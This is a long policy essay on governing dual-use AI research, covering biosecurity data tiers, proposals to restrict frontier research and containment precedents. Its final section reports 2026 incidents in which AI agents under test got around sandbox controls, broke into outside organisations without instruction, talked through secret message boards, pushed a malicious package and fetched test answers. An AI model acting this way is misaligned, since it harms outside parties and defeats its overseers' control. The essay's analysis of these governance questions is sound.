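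Bloomfield and colleagues base their system of governance on four principles, each responding to a problem in earlier American oversight of research. One is that rules should be so clear that reviewers rarely need to use judgement. Under DURC policy, committees must judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", and two committees can disagree about similar experiments. Another is that a neutral body should enforce the rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, has often made the rules for work it funds and left enforcement to committees at the researchers' own institutions.

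Their third principle is a guaranteed deadline for decisions, with a right of appeal. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months, and scientists have complained that some refusals are arbitrary and hard to challenge. A deadline is important under dual-use rules because the researcher bears the burden of proof and cannot work while waiting for a decision. Finally, the rules would apply to all scientists, including those in companies that take no government money. This would close the gap that Grinbaum and Adomaitis found in rules enforced through funding.

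In practice, a lead researcher would classify the planned data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed date. A new Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics would handle the most worrying experiments. Researchers could appeal to an independent body. If Congress were slow to create the board, the NIH could issue a first version of the rules. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that other countries would eventually have to adopt similar rules, because data crosses borders easily.

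The definitions do not yet meet the authors' own standard of clarity. Each level above BDL-0 covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things, a phrase the authors criticise in DURC policy. They leave it to the board to write objective rules that name virus families, types of data and quantities.

Bloomfield and several of the same colleagues also presented the scheme to a wider scientific audience in February 2026, in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a four-page article in *Science*. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares that article with a January framework from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, in which Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello apply tiers to biological AI tools instead of data. Each proposal depends partly on the other. A team that lawfully trained a model on restricted data and then posted the weights would give away much of what the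 restriction was meant to protect.

According to Hanke and colleagues, researchers called for controls on access to data at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, and the five levels came afterwards. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes the scheme as treating a narrow band of biological data like sensitive health records and reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed it, but their endorsement was of access controls in general.

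### Review before anyone trains the model

Data controls affect a project only if it needs restricted data. Hanke and colleagues also propose reviewing certain biological models before anyone builds them. A review would start if the team can reasonably expect the model to have a dangerous capability, or if it plans to train on data from BDL-1 to BDL-4. Reviewers would assess the risks and benefits separately, combine the two assessments and recommend precautions in proportion to the result.

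A team might leave out certain data, for example, or offer the finished model only to approved users. It might also promise to restrict access if later tests reveal a particular ability. As a last resort, reviewers would advise against building the model. Hanke and colleagues want the process to be voluntary at first. Once it has proved workable, they want it to be compulsory for models that could contribute to a pandemic.

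They argue for early review because later precautions are expensive and rare. They cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse. At the National Academies workshop, Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, similarly called the publication stage "way too late" to stop anything. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* describes an investigation in which two research organisations, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, rated 13 biological tools as high-risk. That list is short, but eight of the tools were already open source, so a review of those eight would have had to come earlier.

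The proposal still lacks a scoring system, and few people know enough about AI, biology and national security to apply one. It also relies on lead researchers to report their own projects, although reporting could delay their work and perhaps cost them funding. Hanke and colleagues recommend that two independent reviewers assess each case and that an anonymised register record the decisions. Neither measure would detect unreported projects, but the data condition might help, since an outsider can check what data a model uses more easily than what its developer expected it to do.

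### A drug-discovery model that designed poisons

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example of a harmless project with a dangerous use. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had an AI model that proposed molecules for new medicines and normally avoided toxic ones. When the organisers of a security conference invited the company to speak about misuse, its researchers made the model look for toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that were probably lethal, including a known nerve agent. The researchers had worked with neurotoxins for years, but wrote that the possibility of misuse had never occurred to them.

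These were computer predictions, and a person would still have to make the substance. The data scientist von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and said that the world already has enough such weapons. This argument about marginal risk has some force against the claim that the model made an attack much more likely. It does not address the researchers' other point, that nobody in their field had trained them to ask the question.

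Urbina and colleagues proposed safeguards rather than an end to the research. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* reports that they suggested including a statement on wider effects in funding applications and offering models through an online interface, with code and data available on request. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* adds that they proposed waiting lists to allow time to check users' credentials before giving them access to sensitive models, data or code. An interface could also refuse certain requests.

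The case is hard to cover with a short list because the company was developing medicines, and the five Biosecurity Data Levels cover viruses, not chemistry. A reviewer would have noticed the danger only by asking what would happen if someone reversed the model's goal.

### AI-designed proteins and the screening of DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order check whether a requested sequence would produce something dangerous. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, October 2025), Wittmann and colleagues reported that AI tools could redesign proteins such as the poison ricin so that the screening software no longer recognised them. Publishing the details could have helped the people the screening is meant to stop.

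In *When AI Meets Biology*, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, explains that the team borrowed a practice from computer security, in which researchers keep a newly found flaw secret until a fix is available. The team worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers for ten months to develop better screening, and delayed publication until companies had widely adopted the fix.

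The team then consulted government agencies and outside experts about what to publish. Some wanted full transparency to make the work reproducible, while others urged restraint. The team published the paper but put the sensitive data and software under the control of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and an expert committee decides whether to grant access. Approved users sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS can release material once the risk subsides. Microsoft provided an endowment so that the arrangement does not depend on yearly funding. According to Microsoft, this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information.

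Under this arrangement an outside body decides who gets access, so a rival or critic of Microsoft can still apply to check the work. But approved users receive the material, whereas a trusted research environment would keep it in place. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the National Academies workshop that this makes tiers hard to enforce, because once anybody has a copy, the owner loses control of it. The confidentiality agreement deters careless or dishonest users, but a file cannot be recovered once it has leaked.

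It is also uncertain how much danger the restriction prevents today. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested redesigned versions of harmless proteins in the laboratory. They concluded that current tools cannot reliably redesign a protein so that it both keeps working and escapes detection. The finding weakens the case for permanent secrecy but is compatible with a restriction that IBBIS can relax later.

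### A list covers only the dangers people already know

Sam Weiss Evans opens *When All Research Is Dual Use*, a 2022 essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, with the drug-discovery case. He argues that all research is dual-use and that lists of known pathogens direct attention to the wrong places. Officials focus most of their effort on work they already consider worrying, although new threats are most likely to come from areas nobody is watching. A list may also falsely reassure researchers, who can easily conclude that they have no risks to consider if their project is not on it.

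Evans wants scientists, funders and policymakers to consider security throughout a project. He would teach students to do this, as the iGEM synthetic biology competition does with about 6,000 a year, and add security experts and social scientists to grant review panels. Such training might well have helped the drug-discovery team, because security had never come up in their work.

But training cannot replace a list, because it gives nobody the power to stop a researcher who has considered the danger and still wants to go ahead. If every project counted as dual-use, a regulator with that power would have to review all of science or choose some projects by another method, which would amount to a list. Evans writes that lists will remain "essential", though of very limited use. His objection is strongest against a government that adopts a list and does nothing else.

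Lu and Lewis have a different worry about the label. In *Governance strategies for biological AI*, they argue that the dual-use framing leads policymakers to concentrate on reducing risk and neglect benefits the market won't deliver by itself, such as new antibiotics and treatments for very rare diseases. They would add public investment to risk controls. The separate assessment of benefits that Hanke and colleagues propose would partly address this, and a well-run data system might help research directly. Biological data is often messy and inconsistent, and *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* argues that secure, tiered data sharing can serve science as well as security. Whether it helps science will depend mostly on how long honest applicants have to wait for access.

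### General-purpose models do not fit the list

Hanke and colleagues limit their proposal to biological models because the abilities of general-purpose models are much harder to predict. A chatbot may be able to suggest ideas for a biological weapon even though its developers never intended it to. A form filled in before training would not reveal such an ability, so somebody has to test the finished model, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis recommend. The abilities of biological models that serve many purposes are also hard to predict, but less so.

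A list of separate items can also miss a danger that comes from combining them, because a reviewer could reasonably approve each part without ever seeing the complete system. *From capability uplift to capability governance* suggests that reviewers assess whether the whole "stack" of data, models and other components adds speed, scale, access or autonomy. Hanke and colleagues note that developers are already connecting biological models to AI agents and automated laboratories.

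Whether the university team's cheaper training method would be reviewed depends on how the list is worded. Grinbaum and Adomaitis are concerned that falling costs let more people misuse language models, so their categories would probably include the method. The Biosecurity Data Levels would not, because the team uses no pathogen data. Under the Levels, the team could publish at once, and a malicious group could then train models more cheaply. But a group that wanted a model to design viruses would still need data about viruses, which the method would not provide. Data controls may therefore work even when algorithms spread freely, at least where the dangerous ability depends on scarce data. They would do little about phishing, because models can learn to write phishing messages from ordinary text.

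### A published list points to the hazard

Attackers can also use a list of the most dangerous data to learn what to look for. Supporters can reply that a list need not reveal anything new. *Beyond sequence similarity*, which discusses better screening of DNA orders, recommends that developers begin with well-known hazards, such as certain protein toxins, because so much about them is already public that further work adds very little risk. A regulator could also start its list with well-known hazards.

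This reply works best for old, well-known dangers, but the highest data levels concern new ones. It also conflicts with the demand for clear rules. A precise category, with named virus families and quantities of data, is fairer to researchers than a vague one because they can tell what it covers, but it is also more useful to an attacker. The regulator could publish the general categories and show the details only to laboratories that work with such viruses, but those laboratories would find it harder to challenge the rules in public.

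Restricting access to the listed data makes the list less useful as a guide, but the scheme of Bloomfield and colleagues does not restrict existing data. Anyone who read the definitions could search public databases for older data of the same kind. Hanke and colleagues warn of significant risk when people can fine-tune an open-weight model on sensitive data that is openly available. The scheme would protect more as new measurements replaced the old ones, which might take years.

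## The case for restricting frontier AI research as nuclear weapons research was restricted

The Biosecurity Data Levels would let the university team publish its cheaper training method. Supporters of nuclear-style restriction would stop that method before almost anything else. They think research that makes general AI systems more capable is itself the hazard, whoever does it and whatever they intend. They want governments to forbid some lines of work altogether, which goes further than licensing the export of finished models or asking companies to hold back voluntarily.

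The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is ready to sign.

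### Why controls on chips would not be enough

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ban is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take around two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so Scher and colleagues consider smaller clusters fairly safe.

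Better algorithms would gradually make these limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 10²² in a little over four years, and the 16 chips could train it in a week. Regulators could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The Transformer cut the computing needed to about a seventh, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress, and a different approach to AI might need few chips from the start.

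DeepSeek-V3 is some evidence that better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained it in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 31 million hours on better chips for a version of Llama 3.1 that performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. The company's chief executive said the ban on advanced chips was its real problem, which suggests hardware controls slow a developer down without stopping it.

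The draft treaty therefore restricts four kinds of research: methods that make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training them outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. An international office would classify each restricted activity as controlled (monitored by officials) or prohibited. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. A method that cuts training costs to a tenth falls under the ban, so our team would have to abandon both the project and the paper. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

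### The vulnerable-world argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives the general argument for such measures. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom asks readers to imagine that physicists had found a way to make a nuclear explosion from ordinary household materials. A bomb actually needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that before doing the physics. If bombs had been easy to make, a few murderous people could have destroyed many cities.

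With a technology like that, punishment comes only after the harm is done, and there may be no defence. Society would have to avoid inventing it or watch everyone closely enough to stop each attempt. Bostrom thought halting all technological development was unrealistic, but he saw some promise in slowing particular dangerous lines of research. He treated the hypothesis as a serious possibility, not an established fact.

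Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not show that AI is a black ball. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on expert opinion to argue that it is. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI surpasses people at all tasks. They argue that no other industry would be allowed to run a risk a hundredth as large. The comparison is fair if the 10% figure is roughly right, but that figure is based on judgements about something that has never happened, and other experts put the risk far lower.

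### The attempts to keep fission secret

Physicists had a similar argument in 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had learned in January that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. If each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Szilard wanted to keep any evidence of this from Germany. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls that Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" and put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not small when lives are at stake, and said he would worry if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia.

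Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. He and his friends then proposed a pact among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them and the laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) used the participants' papers to reconstruct what followed. Leading British physicists agreed to help. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality but accepted the majority's wish for a delay.

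Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the pact, which it knew of only through two refugees with little standing. It had already reported in March that fission releases neutrons. The team doubted that everyone would comply, and it feared losing the credit and the money for work on nuclear power. An American press report had also wrongly stated that a team in Washington found the neutrons first, so the secret seemed to be out already. In April, Joliot's team published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, and the New York group released its own papers. Physicists in Britain and Germany read the French estimate and alerted their governments, which began supporting research on uranium.

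Secrecy held the following year. In the spring of 1940, Fermi reluctantly agreed to withhold his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists later measured the absorption wrongly and gave up on carbon, and Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Two physicists in Berkeley then published the first step towards plutonium because they had not noticed its connection with fission. After protests, journal editors accepted a plan by Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin. They sent him papers they were unsure about publishing, and his committee advised which to hold back. He expected those papers to be published later with their original dates. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, describes the arrangement as purely voluntary and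 very successful.

Several things had changed since Joliot refused. German troops were overrunning France, so the danger no longer seemed hypothetical. Breit was a member of the National Academy of Sciences, he needed the cooperation of editors in only one country, and his plan protected authors' claims to priority. But the committee started after the basic facts of fission were public, and it withheld the later results that would have helped someone build a reactor or a bomb.

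### Restricted data and the *Progressive* case

In the autumn of 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania tried to work out the technical details of the atomic bomb for themselves. They had spent the war on radar, so they had no legal duty to keep anything secret, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 closed this gap. It defined "restricted data" as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", together with data on producing fissionable material and using it for power. The new Atomic Energy Commission could release whatever it judged safe. Restricted data is often called "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment someone has the idea, even if that person has never worked for the government. Unauthorised disclosure could lead to a fine or prison. A 1954 act let companies see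 some of the data so that a civilian nuclear industry could develop.

The best-known test of the doctrine came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge temporarily barred publication, which American courts almost never do. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper printed a letter by another writer containing similar information. The government then dropped its case, and the article appeared.

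As Scher and colleagues note, the Supreme Court therefore never had to decide whether the born-secret rule violates the right to free speech. A similar rule for AI algorithms would start with the same legal uncertainty. The case also shows how hard it is to suppress an idea that several people can work out independently, and many AI researchers are working on cheaper training.

### What made nuclear secrecy workable

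Both secrecy and the need for fissionable material made it hard to build a bomb. According to CERN Courier, scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory tried to tell policymakers that the underlying ideas could not stay secret and that many countries and private groups could make bombs if they had the material. Better designs later reduced the amount needed, but every bomb still required some. AI similarly requires chips, but better algorithms keep reducing the number required, and nobody knows where the reduction will end. This difference is the main reason MIRI wants to restrict research. It also weakens the nuclear precedent, because secrecy about algorithms would have to do much of what control of materials did for the bomb.

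Nuclear physics was also a small field. In early 1939 only the Paris and New York groups were doing the crucial experiment, and nearly every important American physics paper went through one editor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Officials could plausibly keep track of a group that size. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, millions more have basic training, and AI researchers can post papers online without an editor's approval. Companies already withhold many of their best methods for commercial reasons, which makes restriction a little easier.

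AI researchers would be harder to persuade to accept restrictions than physicists were. Physicists accepted censorship because they feared a particular enemy. Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier. AI researchers disagree about whether the danger exists, and no quick experiment can settle that the way Szilard's settled whether fission releases neutrons.

The physicists withheld their results from Germany while the Allies went on to build the bomb, whereas MIRI wants the research to stop everywhere, including in the countries that lead it. American nuclear secrecy is therefore good evidence that a government and its scientists can keep results from a rival for a few years, but weak evidence that rivals can agree to give up a line of research for decades. Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons are a closer parallel, and they depend heavily on inspecting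 materials and facilities.

### How much computing a new algorithm needs

Whether governments could enforce a research ban depends partly on the equipment the research requires. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used in pretraining, the main stage of training, for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett, who works at MIRI and helped write the draft treaty, estimated the computing used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The Transformer's inventors used eight older chips with a combined speed of less than a tenth of one H100. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computing in total, mostly because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and do not require training a whole model.

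Barnett then asked which algorithmic innovations people could still have developed under a limit on computing power. About half would have been possible with at most eight H100s, and about half with no more total operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. He concludes that computing caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The eight-chip figure is less certain because Barnett's table gives no hardware speed for 13 innovations. Twelve of those 13 exceeded the GPT-2 limit, so the share possible on eight chips may be below half.

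This result supports MIRI's argument but makes its plan harder to carry out. If a few chips are enough to invent better algorithms, chip controls need a research ban to back them up. But the draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and half of these innovations may have needed only eight. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls clusters of eight H100s "effectively undetectable".

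Scher replies that a newly invented algorithm still has to be tested at scale. People in the industry report that many ideas succeed in small experiments and then fail in large models. Scher also cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. Someone with eight chips might therefore collect promising ideas without learning which would improve a frontier model. Finding out would require many more chips, which would make that person easier to catch.

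Barnett's study does not rule out this reply, because he counted only published successes, not failed experiments or most later tests at scale. He also found that the amount of hardware used for new innovations roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to economise, and a ban would give them one. Scher acknowledges that nobody has publicly established how much a lack of computing power holds back frontier research.

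### Inspecting research

Scher lists 28 ways to check that people are obeying a research ban, and sorts them into four groups by target.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, spying, interviews with researchers, search warrants, sting operations | AI research needs few chips and leaves little physical trace |
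| Organisations that declare themselves | 12 | AI systems that review code, resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers, prepublication review | Inspectors must confirm that they have seen all the relevant code |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks of training runs for new methods, screening of what people ask models to do | Inspectors can't check chips they have not found |
| Spread of knowledge and capable AI | 3 | Better security for algorithms, limits on models that can do AI research | An algorithmic secret can be a small piece of knowledge that is easy to leak |

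Checks on training runs would take advantage of the need to prove ideas at scale. A group that invented a method on a small hidden cluster would want a large data centre to exploit it, and inspectors there could reject any run that used an unfamiliar algorithm. They would miss the group only if it also had a large secret data centre. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for the scheme.

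He expects the law itself to discourage most people, because researchers could face prison, the work would carry a stigma, and investors would leave. He informally estimates that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative and dependent on credible enforcement. Progress might fall less than effort, since the people most likely to continue would include government teams with secret funding.

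Many of the checks are intrusive. Officials might interview researchers, monitor their employment and read what they type. Scher includes polygraphs, though he notes that scientists have not established their reliability for screening. He warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Narayanan and Kapoor feared that restriction would eventually lead to officials deciding which research people may share. The draft treaty would give officials that power from the start.

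Scher and colleagues answer that leaving the research unrestricted would be worse for freedom, because the first people to control a superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten, would hold unprecedented power. This argument will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon, since anyone else would be accepting definite surveillance to prevent a tyranny they consider speculative.

### Capability research and safety research overlap

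The Atomic Energy Act named its subject matter, and officials could usually tell whether a document concerned atomic weapons. The draft treaty instead covers work that would "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence, so officials would have to predict what the research would lead to. A paper on making models read long documents might help lawyers, or it might remove an obstacle to much more capable systems. Scher's 2026 paper does not cover what to prohibit, and the draft treaty leaves that decision to the international office, which could change the definition as the field developed. This would help the office keep up with new methods, but researchers could not be sure that a project would still be legal when they finished it.

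The restrictions would also affect safety researchers. One common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Developers use it to make models refuse harmful requests, but Barnett also lists it among the techniques that have made models more capable. The notes to the draft treaty include such later stages of training in the research to be restricted. The office could exempt safety work, but a company could then describe almost any improvement in reliability as safety.

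Lifting the treaty's ban would also depend on safety research. One condition Scher and colleagues suggest is that the field has had years of success in solving problems of AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But they expect the hardest of these problems to appear only in systems more capable than today's, which the treaty would prevent anyone from building. Researchers could still do useful work on existing models, whose safeguards users regularly defeat. It is unclear how success with those models would convince governments that a far more capable one was safe.

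### When AI systems do the research

MIRI's plan to keep track of researchers assumes they are people. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but anyone can copy an AI system, and a small one may run on a home computer. Capable enough AI would also remove a secret project's need for rare experts, leaving chips as its only requirement.

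Testing ideas might then become the main constraint. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that as AI makes new hypotheses almost free, the cost of checking them will limit science. They discuss science in general, where checking may require a laboratory or a clinical trial, and they expect faster progress in fields where a computer can do the checking. AI research is largely such a field, because researchers usually test a training method by using it to train a model.

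Chips would then matter even more than they do now, and the treaty would depend on finding them. Inspectors would have to look for clusters that run AI systems doing research, as well as clusters that train new models, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Scher would therefore try to prevent developers from building models that can do AI research, or at least from letting the weights spread. If anyone could download those weights, inspectors would need to find nearly every cluster able to run them.

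## The case for containing AI experiments as hazardous laboratory work

Supporters of openness, of short lists and of a nuclear-style ban mostly disagree about who should be able to obtain a new method or model. Other researchers worry about the experiment that produces it, which can harm outsiders even if everyone in the laboratory is honest and nobody publishes anything. Better containment might prevent that harm, but laws against misuse would not, because it involves no misuse.

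Supporters of this position want to regulate where and how an experiment runs, so their approach fits neither ordinary science nor dual-use technology. They can accept free publication of nearly everything, and their rules would cover projects with no military or criminal use. The university team could post its paper on cheaper training at once. But if the team wanted to let a capable model write and run programs, someone would first have to check that those programs could not reach outside computers.

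### Biosafety and biosecurity

Biologists distinguish biosafety, which deals with accidents and errors such as needle pricks, from biosecurity, which deals with theft and deliberate misuse. The rules on dual-use research of concern and the Biosecurity Data Levels belong to biosecurity.

*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that policy on AI and biology has concentrated on misuse and should pay more attention to accidents. Laboratory accidents are frequent but usually do limited damage, while misuse is rarer and often more severe. Many precautions reduce both risks. Allowing only trained people to handle a dangerous sample, for example, makes both theft and spills less likely. GovAI is particularly concerned about hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that mean no harm but lack safety equipment. For automated laboratories, it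 recommends physical containment standards and conditions under which an experiment must stop for review.

Under a biosecurity rule, reviewers look for a harmful use or a suspicious person, and the researcher may have to defend the choice of topic. A biosafety rule is meant to guard against honest mistakes, so the researcher only has to show that the laboratory is adequate. Biosafety rules are therefore easier to apply to a general AI method, whose harmful uses nobody can list in advance.

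AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by running programs and using other tools, blur the distinction between accidents and attacks. If an agent breaks into a company during a test, the laboratory's accident is also an attack on the company.

### How biologists contained recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria infected someone, and Berg postponed the experiment.

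In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, making them produce toxins, and inserting DNA from animal viruses into them. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines and proposed an international meeting. The moratorium had no legal force, but by most accounts biologists kept to it.

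About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if researchers matched physical and biological containment to the estimated hazard. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms with airlocks. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants also agreed that some experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, should wait because no available containment was good enough.

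According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, the conference statement became the blueprint for the NIH Guidelines. It also influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories still use. The NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and specified which combination each class of experiment required. Institutions had to set up committees to check that their laboratories complied. The guidelines bound only recipients of federal funding, although many companies followed them voluntarily.

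The NIH began to relax the rules in 1978. Nobody had traced an illness to recombinant DNA, and the laboratory strain of *E. coli* turned out to survive poorly in the gut. NIH scientists also put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus. By the early 1980s, most recombinant DNA experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later said the alarm had been unjustified. The good safety record doesn't show whether he was right, because it could be due to either strict containment or a harmless technique. The mouse experiment is better evidence because it measured the hazard directly. The useful part of the precedent for governing AI is that biologists started with strict rules while they knew little and had a way to find out whether they could loosen them.

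### What Asilomar left out

The conference excluded biological weapons. According to Rice University, people at the time thought the new Biological Weapons Convention had largely resolved the issue. Yousif Shamoo, a biochemist at Rice, argues that later revelations of treaty violations justify condemning these weapons again. When scientists met in 2025 to mark the conference's 50th anniversary, they put biological weapons on the agenda.

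The public had little part in the conference either. Scientists invited mainly other scientists, along with a few lawyers and some journalists. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that year that the scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel let the work go ahead with some extra safeguards.

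Leaving out misuse would be a more serious gap for AI than for biology. Biologists at Asilomar could treat an organism as contained if it stayed in the laboratory, but AI developers usually plan to release what they make, and a criminal may still misuse a model that caused no accident during testing. Containment can therefore supplement the other positions but not replace them.

### The escapes of 2026

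In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate programs from other systems. In the test, called ExploitGym, agents try to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks, according to the Greek news site Infocom. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards because a model's refusal to attack reveals little about its ability to do so.

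OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the agents circumvented the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, although nobody had told them to target it. Fortune (2026) reports that they reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and then used stolen credentials.

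The news agency dpa-AFX reports that more than 1,200 agents were involved and that they communicated through secret message boards. A reviewer checking the project for misuse beforehand would have found none, because its purpose was to measure a danger.

OpenAI also took several days to notice that its agents were loose, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the company later admitted it could have reacted sooner.

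The news led Anthropic to examine more than 141,000 of its own test runs. It disclosed three cases, the earliest in April, in which its models had broken into outside organisations. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, which reached 15 systems before it was removed. Two of the organisations learned of the break-ins from Anthropic. Three cases in 141,000 runs is a tiny proportion, but a laboratory that runs so many tests needs a much lower failure rate than one that runs a few dozen.

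Infocom also describes failures at Meta and at Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3. The barriers failed in different ways.

| Developer | What its models reached | How the barrier failed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems | The agents found ways around working controls |
| Anthropic | Three outside organisations | A testing partner had left its environment connected to the internet by mistake |
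| Meta | One outside company | The testers made a similar mistake |
| Moonshot | Test answers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code | The model bypassed the limits of its sandbox |

Anthropic and Meta could probably have prevented their cases with a checklist. The OpenAI case is more worrying because the agents defeated a barrier the laboratory had built. OpenAI had another failure in September, after it had started to strengthen its defences. An agent in training used a gap in the internet restrictions to question a public chatbot, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

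Most of this evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic found its cases only because it looked for them, so the number of published incidents is a minimum.

### The October 2026 letter

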